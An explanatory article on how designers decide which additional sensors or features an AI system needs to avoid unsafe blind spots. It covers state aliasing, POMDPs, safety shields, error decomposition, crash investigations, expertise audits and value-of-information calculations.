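# Deciding which new observations an AI system needs in order to behave safely

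## What is a blind spot, and what can a new observation do about it?

An AI system chooses its actions based on what it can observe, such as camera images, sensor readings, the entries in a patient's record, or a user's answer to a question. Two situations can look the same in these observations but require different actions, and a system that treats them alike will act wrongly in one of them. Designers can often add an observation that distinguishes the two. But observations cost money and take time, some intrude on privacy, and there are usually more candidates than designers can use. Statistics, decision theory and machine learning offer methods for choosing among them. Researchers built most of these methods to reduce uncertainty or improve predictions, which is not quite the same as preventing harm.

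*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that learns to drive in a simulator by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward). The simulator covers steering, turning and stopping, but it contains no ambulances or fire engines. On a real road, the agent confidently keeps driving when it comes near an ambulance, because its representation of the scene is the same whether or not an ambulance is present. It should pull over and stop for the ambulance, and otherwise drive on at the speed limit. More practice in the simulator cannot help, because an agent that receives the same input in both situations has no basis for learning to respond differently to them.

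### Aliasing and blind spots

An *observation* is anything the system can base its actions on, such as a sensor reading, a data feature, a test result or an answer to a question. *State aliasing* occurs when the system cannot tell different real situations apart because they produce the same observations. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, called this perceptual aliasing and studied it in a program that rearranges piles of blocks. The program could register the features of only two blocks at a time, and two different piles produced the same 20-bit description whenever it attended to similar parts of them.

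Aliasing, in which different situations look the same to a system, can be "a blessing or a curse", as Whitehead and Ballard wrote. It can help because most of what distinguishes one pile of blocks or one street from another has no bearing on the task, and a system that registered all of it would be overwhelmed. It does harm when it creates a *blind spot*, a set of such situations in at least one of which the system's chosen action is unacceptable.

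Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave this a formal condition. Many real states map to each simulator state. Let *m* be a simulator state and let π(*m*) be the action the agent has learned to take there. A function *A*(*r*, *a*), which stands for the judgement of a human or some other better-informed overseer, equals 0 if action *a* is acceptable in the real state *r*, and 1 if it is not. Then *m* is a blind spot if

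*A*(*r*, π(*m*)) = 1 for at least one real state *r* that maps to *m*.

Because the definition requires only one real state in which the action is unacceptable, a single report of an unacceptable action proves that *m* is a blind spot. Reports of acceptable actions, however many, can't rule this out, because the action may be unacceptable in another real state that maps to *m* and hasn't been encountered yet. Whether *m* is a blind spot depends on the policy as well as the sensors, since a different action in *m* might be acceptable in every real state that maps to it. It also depends on the overseer's standard for an acceptable action, so the same agent with the same sensors has more blind spots under a strict overseer than under a lenient one. In their experiments, which trained a model to predict blind spots in two simple games, the researchers counted an action as acceptable if its long-run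 value was close enough to that of the best action.

A *safety-relevant distinction* is a difference between look-alike situations that changes which actions are acceptable, such as whether an ambulance is present. An agent that can't see the colour of the parked cars is no less safe in this example, because the colour doesn't affect which actions are acceptable.

This is a narrower standard than the one Whitehead and Ballard needed. They considered a row of eight states with a reward of 5,000 at the right-hand end, where moving right is always the best action, and merged the third state with the sixth. With future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.8 per step, the best achievable return is 2,048 from the third state and 4,000 from the sixth. The learner averages the two, which makes the third state look better than it is. From the fourth state, the learner then begins to step back towards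 the third instead of forward to the goal, and the policy never settles. So aliasing can prevent an agent from learning a stable policy even when the same action is right in both merged states. A designer who wants a well-trained agent may therefore have reason to separate the two states, while a designer who asks only which actions are acceptable in them does not.

### What memory can do

A system may not need a new sensor if the observations it already has, combined over time, are enough. The usual tool for checking this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of an agent that acts over time without seeing the true state of the world. It specifies the possible states, actions and observations, the probability of each next state after each action, the probability of each observation, and the reward for each action in each state.

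*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives an example with four cells in a row. The third is the goal and the other three look identical. An agent starts in one of those three with equal probability and tries to move east. Each attempt succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. If the agent does not see the goal after one attempt, the probabilities become 0.10 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. If it tries again and still does not see the goal, it can be 74% confident that it is in the fourth cell, although its view has not changed. The agent carries forward this probability distribution over states, called its *belief state*, which summarises everything that past actions and observations reveal about where it is.

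Aliasing is therefore harmful only if the system can't tell the situations apart even from its whole history of inputs. Memory doesn't help the driver from the simulator, because no earlier input showed any sign of the ambulance either.

Not every mistake comes from a missing observation, either. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021), participants cooked dishes from memory in a kitchen where they couldn't tell salt from sugar. They mixed the two up, and they also forgot ingredients. A label on the jar would prevent the mix-ups but not the forgetting, which calls for practice or reminders.

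### When caution is enough, and when it is not

If one action is acceptable in all the situations that look alike to the system, the system can avoid the danger of a blind spot without a new sensor by taking that action whenever it receives those observations. The shared action will often be slower or more expensive than the situation requires. An extra observation would then make the system more efficient by letting it avoid needless caution.

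If no action appears on every list, no policy is safe with the current observations. The tiger problem, Kaelbling and colleagues' best-known example, has this form. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100 and opening the other gives +10, so a blind guess averages −45. Neither door is acceptable in both situations, so the agent needs either another observation or *abstention*, which means declining to act or answer, or handing over to a person, until more is known. The agent can get another observation by listening, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time.

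A new observation can resolve a blind spot without identifying the exact situation, as long as it splits the blind spot into groups whose members share an acceptable action. Suppose a system can't tell three situations apart. Actions *a* and *b* are acceptable in the first, *b* and *c* in the second, and *a* and *c* in the third. No action is acceptable in all three, but every pair shares one. A sensor that distinguishes any one situation from the other two is therefore enough, even if the system still can't tell those two apart.

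The same test appears in formal work on *shields*, filters that block an agent's unsafe actions while it learns and acts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that tracks the *belief support*, the set of states the agent might be in given its history. The shield permits an action only if, whichever of those states is the true one and whatever the agent observes next, some policy can still avoid the forbidden states for certain and reach the goal with probability one. Computing this requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. The paper's example of an aliased danger is switching on a light, which is useful and safe in most situations but not when there is a gas leak. A shield that cannot rule out a leak has to block the switch every time.

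This guarantee can make shields more cautious than the task requires. A shield that only has to avoid forbidden states, with no goal to reach, may block every action and leave the agent stuck. Shields also take a lot of computation, because the number of belief supports grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) reduced this computation by splitting a problem into parts, and handled environments about a hundred times larger than earlier model-based methods could.

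The tiger example shows how far a guarantee of this kind can differ from a calculation of average reward. Over many trials, the policy with the highest expected reward is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. By Bayes' rule, the tiger is still behind that door about 3% of the time. By a shield's standard, this is no better than a blind guess, because a listener who errs 15% of the time can never rule out either side, and both states stay in the belief support however long the agent listens. Whether a noisy sensor "resolves" a blind spot therefore depends on whether a small remaining probability of disaster is tolerable. The literature does not settle this, and probably should not, since the tolerable probability will differ between a delayed delivery and a blocked ambulance.

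Abstaining is appropriate only if waiting is acceptable in every one of the look-alike situations. A stopped car, for example, can itself be a hazard. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a driverless Waymo vehicle blocked a street during the response to a shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026 and forced an ambulance to find another route. A police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving, and local officials said that it had not significantly hindered the response. The OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator has since documented several cases of autonomous vehicles blocking ambulances and fire engines or entering active emergency scenes. A blocked street does not by itself show that an observation was missing, because a car may detect an ambulance and still choose the wrong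 manoeuvre.

### Choosing for all cases or for one

A *design-time choice* is a decision about which sensor or feature to add to the system for all future cases. Waymo made one when it fitted its minivans with an audio detection system for sirens. Waymo (2017) explained that the system could detect sounds twice as far away as the company's previous sensors could, and was learning to identify where a siren came from, so that a car might pull over for an emergency vehicle behind it but yield at an intersection to one ahead. A detector that registered only that a siren was present would leave those two situations aliased, even though the difference matters for safety.

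A *run-time choice* decides which available measurement to take, or which question to ask, in the case at hand. A doctor makes one by ordering a blood test and waiting for the result before considering a scan. Run-time choices help most when the useful observation varies from case to case. Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, describe an extreme example in which one feature indicates which of many others is relevant to the present case. With twenty such others, a fixed set must contain all twenty-one features to be accurate every time, while a system that chooses at run time needs only the indicator and the one feature it identifies. But a run-time choice can only draw on what somebody provided at design time, so a car built without a microphone can't choose to listen for a siren.

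Three families of methods address these choices. *Value of information* is how much the expected utility of the best decision rises when the system can make an observation before deciding, so it ranks observations by how much they improve what the system does. *Bayesian experimental design* chooses the experiment with the highest expected utility under a probabilistic model. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains that this utility is usually the information gained about some unknown quantity. *Active feature acquisition* learns a policy that acquires features one at a time for each case and then makes a prediction, balancing accuracy against the resources used to acquire the features.

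### A junction with two sensors on offer

We can compare them with a small invented example. A vehicle nearing a junction can drive on or yield. An emergency vehicle is coming with probability 0.01, and the road is wet with probability 0.5, independently. Driving on incurs a loss of 1,000 if an emergency vehicle comes and no loss otherwise. Yielding always incurs a loss of 2, for the delay.

| Action | Emergency vehicle coming | No emergency vehicle | Expected cost without sensors |
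|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Yield | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without sensors, the vehicle cannot tell these situations apart, and it has a blind spot if it drives on. Yielding removes the danger because it is acceptable in all of them, and it also gives better results on average than driving on. The vehicle therefore yields at every junction, although nobody is coming in 99 cases out of 100.

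The designer can buy one of two sensors. One detects sirens, which gives information about the rare event that makes driving on so dangerous. The other detects moisture, which gives information about a fact that is as uncertain as a coin toss but, in this example, doesn't change how dangerous either action is.

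## How can one tell that an observation is missing, and which one?

The designer in the junction example already knew that sirens mattered. More often, a designer starts from a mistake, such as a collision or a premature hospital discharge, and has to work out why the system made it. The system may be missing an observation, but it may also have learned from too little data, have a model too simple to use its existing inputs, or have an objective that rewards the wrong behaviour. Adding a sensor to fix one of these other problems adds expense without correcting the mistake.

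| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing observation | Identical inputs call for different actions, and error stops falling whatever the model or the amount of data | A new sensor, feature, test or question |
| Too little data | Error keeps falling as the designer adds examples | More examples |
| Weak model | A more flexible model does better on the same inputs | A better model |
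| Wrong objective | The system scores well on its own objective, but an overseer rejects its actions | A different objective or rule |

Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, proved that a similar list covers every mistake a trained classifier can make. A *boundary error* comes from a lack of data and disappears once the designer adds the misclassified case, correctly labelled, to the training set. A *representation error* remains after this addition because no classifier the algorithm can produce fits all the training examples. Either the inputs lack a feature needed to tell the examples apart, or the type of model is too limited. A *learner error* occurs when a suitable classifier exists but training does not select it, for instance because a penalty on complexity gives a wrong classifier a better score. A *mislabelling error* comes from a wrong label in the training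 set.

Such a penalty is a narrow kind of wrong objective. Designers can also specify the wrong goal and build a system that achieves it fully. No analysis of the system's inputs will reveal this, so somebody has to look at the actions that score well and judge whether they are acceptable.

### Identical inputs and error floors

The most direct sign of a missing observation is a pair of cases with identical inputs but no acceptable action in common. The designer has to check the labels before buying a sensor. Meek gives the example of two objects with identical recorded features but opposite labels. A feature may be missing or one label may be wrong, and the designer cannot tell which from the data alone. Meek therefore suggests finding the smallest set of examples that still produces an error and showing it to a person.

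A model can also give wrong answers because it is too weak, even when no observation is missing. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. The model's inputs are different for each of the four combinations of switches, so no observation is missing. But a linear classifier can only separate "yes" from "no" with a straight line, so it gets at least one combination wrong. A more flexible model gets all four right with the same inputs.

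Exact matches become rare as the number of inputs grows, and designers then need a statistical test. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's expected error into three parts to decide whether to collect more examples or more variables. For squared error the split is

expected error = noise + bias + variance.

*Noise* is the error of the best possible prediction from the available inputs. *Bias* is the squared difference between that best prediction and the model's average prediction over many training sets. *Variance* is how much the predictions from individual training sets scatter around this average. More examples reduce variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias. Noise is the same for every model, and only additional variables can lower it.

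To estimate the parts, the researchers trained models on samples of increasing size *n* and fitted the curve

error(*n*) = α*n*^(−β) + δ,

where δ is the floor that error approaches with unlimited data. If α is 1.2, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.08, for example, the error is 20% with 100 examples, 9.2% with 10,000 and still 8.1% with a million. The floor contains noise and any bias that more data cannot remove, so it does not by itself prove that an observation is missing. The designer can train a more flexible model on the same inputs to see whether the floor drops. Because noise is the same for both models, a drop means that bias was part of the problem.

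Chen and colleagues studied why models make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. One of their models used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of the women who did and 38.8% of the men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people shrank the gap in this error by 40%, so part of the cause was too little data. But the fitted curves predicted a gap of about four percentage points even with unlimited data.

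The researchers then looked for places where the gap was largest. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men, while in all other occupations it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. They suggested that the census variables might explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case a finer division of managerial jobs could help. They did the same for a model that predicted death in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients. Among cancer patients, its error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. A designer can use such a cluster to decide where to look for a new variable, although more examples might also close the gap.

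The noise floor is hard to measure. Chen and colleagues note that estimates of noise are not guaranteed to converge on the true value without further assumptions about the data. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers often cannot estimate noise or bias directly because they typically lack the best possible classifier.

Another problem for safety is that the error floor is an average over all cases. At the junction, a model that always predicts "no emergency vehicle" is wrong once in 100 cases, so the floor without a siren detector is only 1%. The floor for predicting whether the road is wet without a moisture sensor is 50%. A designer who tried to reduce the higher floor first would buy the moisture sensor, which makes no difference to safety.

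### What two cars had registered before they hit a pedestrian

If a system keeps recordings, the designer can check more directly by searching the raw data for the fact that should have changed the action. Two well-documented crashes show how this works in practice.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under automated control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, but the road was dry and had street lighting, according to the summary of *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car had radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

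These sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the NTSB's findings. But the software kept changing its classification of her and made no allowance for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. According to the article *Blind Spot*, it also discarded its record of her movement with each change, and so failed to recognise that she was heading into the car's path. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's developers had disabled the car's emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified her and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. That is Uber's own estimate, but together with the detection record it makes a missing sensor an unlikely explanation for the crash.

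The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 is harder to classify. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The taxi then dragged her about 20 feet because its software had wrongly identified the impact as a side collision and was trying to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to analyse the cause, found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman before the other car hit her, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

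Immediately before the taxi hit her, however, its lidar could register only her raised leg, according to a passage of the report that The Autopian quoted. With so few detections, the collision software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it. Yet a wide-angle camera could see her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the car detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them. So the software that decided what to do after the collision lacked an observation that another part of the same car had. Connecting the two might have been enough, without new hardware.

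Cruise responded with a software recall that affected 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Exponent reported no fault in the sensors, but sensors that work properly may still be the wrong set. Koopman (2024), who reconstructed the crash from Exponent's report and a law firm's, points out that both reports explicitly excluded safety engineering. Safety engineering includes the question of whether a driverless car should have a sensor that can detect a person underneath it.

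### Learning where the blind spots are

Recordings help after a failure, but a designer would prefer to find blind spots beforehand. In the 2018 study that introduced the ambulance example, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that each state the agent can represent is a blind spot. The training labels came from an overseer who could see the true state and either corrected the agent as it acted or demonstrated the task.

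Both kinds of feedback can mislead the agent. *State representation noise* arises because the agent has to assign labels from many real situations to one state. It may be told a dozen times that driving on is acceptable, each time on a street without an ambulance, and be falsely reassured about streets with one. *Action mismatch noise* arises when the agent only watches a demonstration. If the overseer steers left where the agent would have steered right, the agent records a possible error, which is a false alarm if both actions were acceptable.

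The researchers combined the labels with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a standard method for reconciling unreliable labels. The algorithm starts with the average label for each state and estimates how often safe states and blind spots receive each label. It then uses those rates to revise its estimate of whether each state is a blind spot, and repeats until the estimates settle. The researchers fixed the false alarm rate at zero for feedback that cannot contain false alarms, such as corrections. A second model then extended the results to states that the overseer had never labelled. This step assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. For example, an agent with no concept of an ambulance may still detect that a vehicle is unusually large.

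The researchers tested this in two simple video games with a simulated overseer. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. After training, some of the fruit on the right-hand side of the screen is bad, but the agent can't tell it from good fruit. Being directly underneath bad fruit carries a penalty of 100. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes. After training, some pipes are made of copper, and flying high near them carries the same penalty, but the agent can't observe the material.

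The table gives the results in Catcher for states that the overseer had not labelled. The F1 score combines the share of predicted blind spots that were real with the share of real ones that the model found, and 1 is perfect. A strict overseer accepts only the best action, and a lenient one objects only to serious mistakes.

| Source of labels | F1, strict overseer | F1, lenient overseer |
|---|---|---|
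| Verdicts on the agent's action in random states | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Corrections while the agent acts | 0.461 | 0.520 |
| Demonstrations, every mismatch counted as an error | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations, with verdicts on the mismatches | 0.453 | 0.152 |

Random states gave by far the best maps, but an overseer usually cannot put a real car in random situations. Demonstrations did badly with a lenient overseer because a competent demonstrator avoids danger. In Catcher, the demonstrator moved away from bad fruit early, so the agent got no labels for states near it.

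The researchers also let the agent use its map to decide when to ask for help. In FlappyBird with a lenient overseer, an agent that never asked scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. With a map learned from corrections, the agent asked in 14% of states and scored −125, closing a little over half of the gap. With a map learned from demonstrations and verdicts, it asked in 5% of states and scored −373, worse than never asking. The demonstrations had covered the approach to the pipes, where the agent's action was still acceptable, so the agent did not ask for help there and went on to fly too high.

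### How much reassurance a clean record gives

One report of an unacceptable action is enough to prove a blind spot, while favourable reports can only limit how common the dangerous situations are. Suppose the agent's action is unacceptable in a fraction *p* of the situations that look alike to it, and the overseer judges *n* of them, drawn independently. The probability that all *n* reports are favourable is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

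(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3%, and after 300 it could be 1%.

In the junction example, an emergency vehicle comes in 1% of cases, so a car that always drove on would have about a 5% chance of passing 300 junctions without meeting one. With the example's penalties of 1,000 and 2, driving on is the better policy only if emergency vehicles come in fewer than 0.2% of cases. Establishing that from a record with no emergency vehicles alone would take about 1,500 trials.

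The calculation also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble the conditions of use. Fifteen hundred passes through one quiet junction at noon provide little evidence about a junction next to a hospital. Feedback that an overseer gives during continuous driving has a similar weakness, because consecutive moments are nearly the same situation.

### What experts can tell apart

In a simulation, an overseer can be allowed to see the true state. In medicine, nobody has complete information, but a doctor may know things that an algorithm does not. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for such extra knowledge that does not require anyone to say what it is.

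If an expert knows nothing relevant beyond the algorithm's inputs, the expert's prediction doesn't help predict the outcome once those inputs are known. The test pairs patients who have identical inputs, then tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions. Repeating this many times produces shuffled sets of decisions. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than nearly all the shuffled ones, the doctors were telling apart patients who look the same to any algorithm that uses only those inputs.

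The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine inputs, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The outcome was whether the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or had to return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60% of patients, and would have caught 98% of those who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

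By these figures the doctors added little. But in 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, a swap would have changed the number of errors. It would have added errors in 42 of those pairs and removed errors in 2, a result that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. This is clearer evidence of a missing observation than either of the car crashes. One candidate is whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score leaves this out and the medical record may too, but a doctor can ask the patient. However, the test assumes that the doctor's decision does not itself affect the outcome.

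Identical inputs are common with nine coarse measurements but not with images. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replaced "identical" with "indistinguishable to every algorithm in a chosen class". A set of cases *S* is α-indistinguishable for a class *F* of algorithms if, for every *f* in *F*,

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ α.

Within *S*, the predictions of every algorithm in the class vary with the outcome by at most a small amount α. If an expert's predictions do vary with the outcome there, the expert is using something that the algorithms are not. The researchers proved that a simple linear formula based on the expert's prediction then has a lower squared error within *S* than any algorithm in the class. The improvement is at least four times the square of the covariance between the expert's prediction and the outcome, minus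 2α.

They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with eight leading algorithms and three radiologists looking for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms marked the same 148 patients (29.6%) as having the condition. In this group, the three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the healthy patients, but missed between 7% and 27% of those who were ill.

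The radiologists had seen only the same X-rays, so whatever they used was in the image, and the eight algorithms had failed to extract it. The gap therefore doesn't show that the algorithms needed another observation. It points to two of the four causes of error, a weak model or too little data. The test identifies a missing observation only if the class *F* is broad enough to include every useful way of reading the inputs, or if the inputs are identical, as they were for the bleeding patients.

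A broad class requires a lot of data, however. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) returned to the bleeding patients and found that 2,893 of them fell into 669 groups with identical inputs. Most groups had too few people to show where the doctors' knowledge helped. When the researchers instead grouped patients whom small decision trees could not distinguish, they got seven groups, and the doctors' decisions were still informative within them. Adding those decisions to the prediction lowered the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. Evidently, doctors can have information that the inputs lack even when adding their decisions does not improve the average prediction by much.

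### Naming the missing observation

None of these tests says what to measure. If the designer has a list of features that the system might be failing to observe, its behaviour can help to pick out the right one. In their 2021 study, Ramakrishnan and colleagues treated the hidden features as an unknown to infer by Bayes' rule. Let *b* list which features the actor cannot see, and let η be the rate at which it makes random slips. After watching actions *a*ᵢ in true states *s*ᵢ, the observer calculates

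*P*(*b*, η | data) ∝ *P*(*b*) *P*(η) ∏ᵢ *P*(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *b*, η).

For each possible *b*, the calculation removes the hidden features from the true state, substitutes what the actor might assume in their place, and works out how likely the observed action would be under those assumptions. An actor that walks up to red objects as if they were green, for example, is probably blind to colour. In a grid world with such an actor, the calculation gave the correct *b* a probability of 70% after 100 observations.

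The kitchen experiment with salt and sugar was harder because people made many unrelated mistakes. Of 2,420 recorded actions, about 7% were errors over salt and sugar and 17% were other errors. The method identified exactly the right set of hidden ingredients about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. It performed very poorly when the researchers fixed the assumed rate of slips at 1%, because it then attributed forgetfulness to further blind spots. A designer who underestimates ordinary carelessness may therefore buy sensors for features that the system can already observe. The method also requires an observer who already knows all the relevant features, so it cannot identify any that the observer doesn't know about.

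To extend the list, a designer can show people the situations that the system confuses and ask what differs. The answers depend on how the designer asks, as Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015) found in *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, using videos of a man signing in American Sign Language. When workers described ten videos one at a time, their 33 tags described his beard, his clothes or the fact that he was gesturing, and every tag fitted every video. The researchers then showed three examples at once and asked for a feature that two shared and the third lacked.

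With random sets of three, most answers repeated the obvious distinction between one-handed and two-handed signs. The researchers therefore had workers label all the examples for each new feature, and from then on showed only sets of three that no known feature could split. After 35 questions about the signs, this adaptive method had produced an average of 24.5 distinct and useful features, compared with 12.5 from random sets and 9 from individual tags. The method selects aliased examples, which a designer with a blind spot needs, but people may report any difference they notice, whether or not it matters for safety. To direct the method at a blind spot, the designer could compare only situations with the same inputs, some in which the system's action was acceptable and some in which it was not.

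Language models can now do some of this work. *GenZ* (2025) describes a method that gives a model two groups of items and asks what characteristic separates them. In one example, the items are films, and one group includes *Armageddon*, *Con Air* and *Twister*. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), a language model proposes yes-or-no features and checks every training text for them, and a simple classifier learns from the answers. The language model then receives the classifier's errors and a measure of how much each feature contributed, and proposes a revised set.

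The proposals need checking, since a language model may suggest a plausible feature that has little to do with the examples it was given. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports a run that produced 32 features, 21 of which passed reliability tests. One rejected feature was "Narrative framing and tone", which the language model cited regardless of which items it was comparing.

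A feature that a model computes from stored text can make better use of the information already recorded, so it mainly remedies a weak model. It cannot recover a fact that nobody recorded, such as whether a bleeding patient takes blood thinners. A language model might well suggest asking about blood thinners, but someone would still have to ask patients and record their answers. Because new variables are expensive to measure, Chen and colleagues recommend estimating how useful a candidate would be before collecting it on a large scale.

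## What is an observation worth to a decision before it is made?

An observation can improve a decision only by changing it. If a vehicle would yield at a junction regardless of what its moisture sensor reads, the sensor doesn't improve that decision, however much it reveals about the road. *Value of information* (VoI) measures how much an observation is expected to improve a decision, and a designer can calculate it before buying anything.

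Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966, according to van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*. His example was a building contractor bidding for a government contract who could pay to learn the lowest competing bid. Raiffa and Schlaifer had already set out to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable in the economic analysis of sampling problems in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000).

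Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the utility of action *a* in situation *s*, and let *o* be a possible reading of the observation *O*. Then

VoI(*O*) = Σₒ *P*(*o*) maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *o*] − maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)].

To calculate the first term, the designer takes each possible reading, updates the probabilities of the situations by Bayes' rule, and finds the expected utility of the best action. The designer then averages these utilities, weighting each by the probability of its reading. The second term is the expected utility of the best action without the observation.

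VoI can't be negative under these definitions, because the system can always ignore the reading and do what it would have done anyway. This holds only if the probabilities are right and the observation requires no money, time or loss of privacy. If it does require any of these, the designer expresses the loss in units of utility and subtracts it from the VoI. At run time, the system compares the loss with the VoI in the case at hand. At design time, the designer multiplies the average VoI per case by the number of cases the system will face and compares the product with the price of the sensor.

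### Perfect and imperfect information

*Perfect information* reveals the true situation, while *imperfect information* only shifts the probabilities. In the tiger problem, a blind guess between the two doors earns −45 on average. An agent that knew where the tiger was would always get the prize of 10, so perfect information is worth the difference, 55.

Listening once indicates the correct side 85% of the time. If the agent must then open a door, it averages 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. One listen is therefore worth 38.5, or 37.5 after subtracting the penalty of 1 for listening. The value of perfect information, which is 55 for this agent, is the upper limit for any imperfect source of information about the same situation, including any listening device.

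### When one sensor is better for every decision

The formula requires a list of actions and utilities, which a designer may not have yet. In some cases, one sensor is at least as good as another whatever the actions and utilities are. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) worked out when this is true. An experiment here is anything that produces a reading whose probabilities depend on the true state. Experiment α is *more informative* than experiment β if, for every possible set of actions and losses, a person with α can achieve every pattern of expected losses across the states that a person with β can.

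α is *sufficient* for β if somebody who sees only α's reading could imitate β by altering that reading at random. In symbols, there is a rule *Q* for altering the readings, which does not depend on the state *s*, such that

*P*(β = *b* | *s*) = Σₐ *Q*(*b* | *a*) *P*(α = *a* | *s*),

where *a* here stands for a reading of α. Blackwell's theorem states that α is more informative than β exactly when α is sufficient for β. One direction is easy to see, since a person with α can imitate β and then follow whatever rule would have worked with β. The converse is harder. Blackwell proved it for two states in the 1951 paper and in general two years later.

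A designer can use the theorem to discard a candidate without estimating any losses. A siren detector that also reports direction is sufficient for one that reports only whether there is a siren, because deleting the direction from the first reading gives the second. If the more detailed detector costs no more, the designer can discard the other. Blackwell also showed that the ranking still holds when the designer adds the same further experiment to both, provided its reading is independent of theirs given the state.

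Most pairs of sensors have no such ranking. A siren detector's readings cannot be altered to reproduce those of a moisture sensor, or the reverse. The moisture sensor may well be more useful for deciding when to start braking. Any score that ignores the decision, such as the amount of information a sensor provides, therefore cannot rank the two correctly for every use.

### The two sensors at the junction

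At the junction, a vehicle without sensors always yields, for a loss of 2, because driving on has a 0.01 probability of a loss of 1,000. The table shows what happens if each sensor is perfect.

| Sensor | Reading | Probability | Best action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siren | Siren | 0.01 | Yield | 2 |
| Siren | No siren | 0.99 | Drive on | 0 |
| Moisture | Wet | 0.5 | Yield | 2 |
| Moisture | Dry | 0.5 | Yield | 2 |

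With the siren sensor, the average loss falls to 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so the sensor is worth 1.98 per junction. If it costs 10,000 in the same units, its total benefit matches its cost after about 5,050 junctions. The moisture sensor is worth 0 because driving on still has an expected loss of 10 after either reading, so the vehicle yields as before.

At this junction, the siren sensor's entire value comes from removing the 99 needless stops in every 100, because a vehicle that always yields has no crashes to prevent. If the probability of an emergency vehicle is instead 0.001, driving on has an expected loss of 1, which is less than the loss of 2 from yielding. A vehicle without sensors therefore drives on and causes one crash per thousand junctions, while a vehicle with the siren sensor causes none. The sensor reduces the average loss from 1 to 0.002, so it is worth 0.998.

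For any probability *p*, the value of the siren sensor is

min(1,000*p*, 2) − 2*p*.

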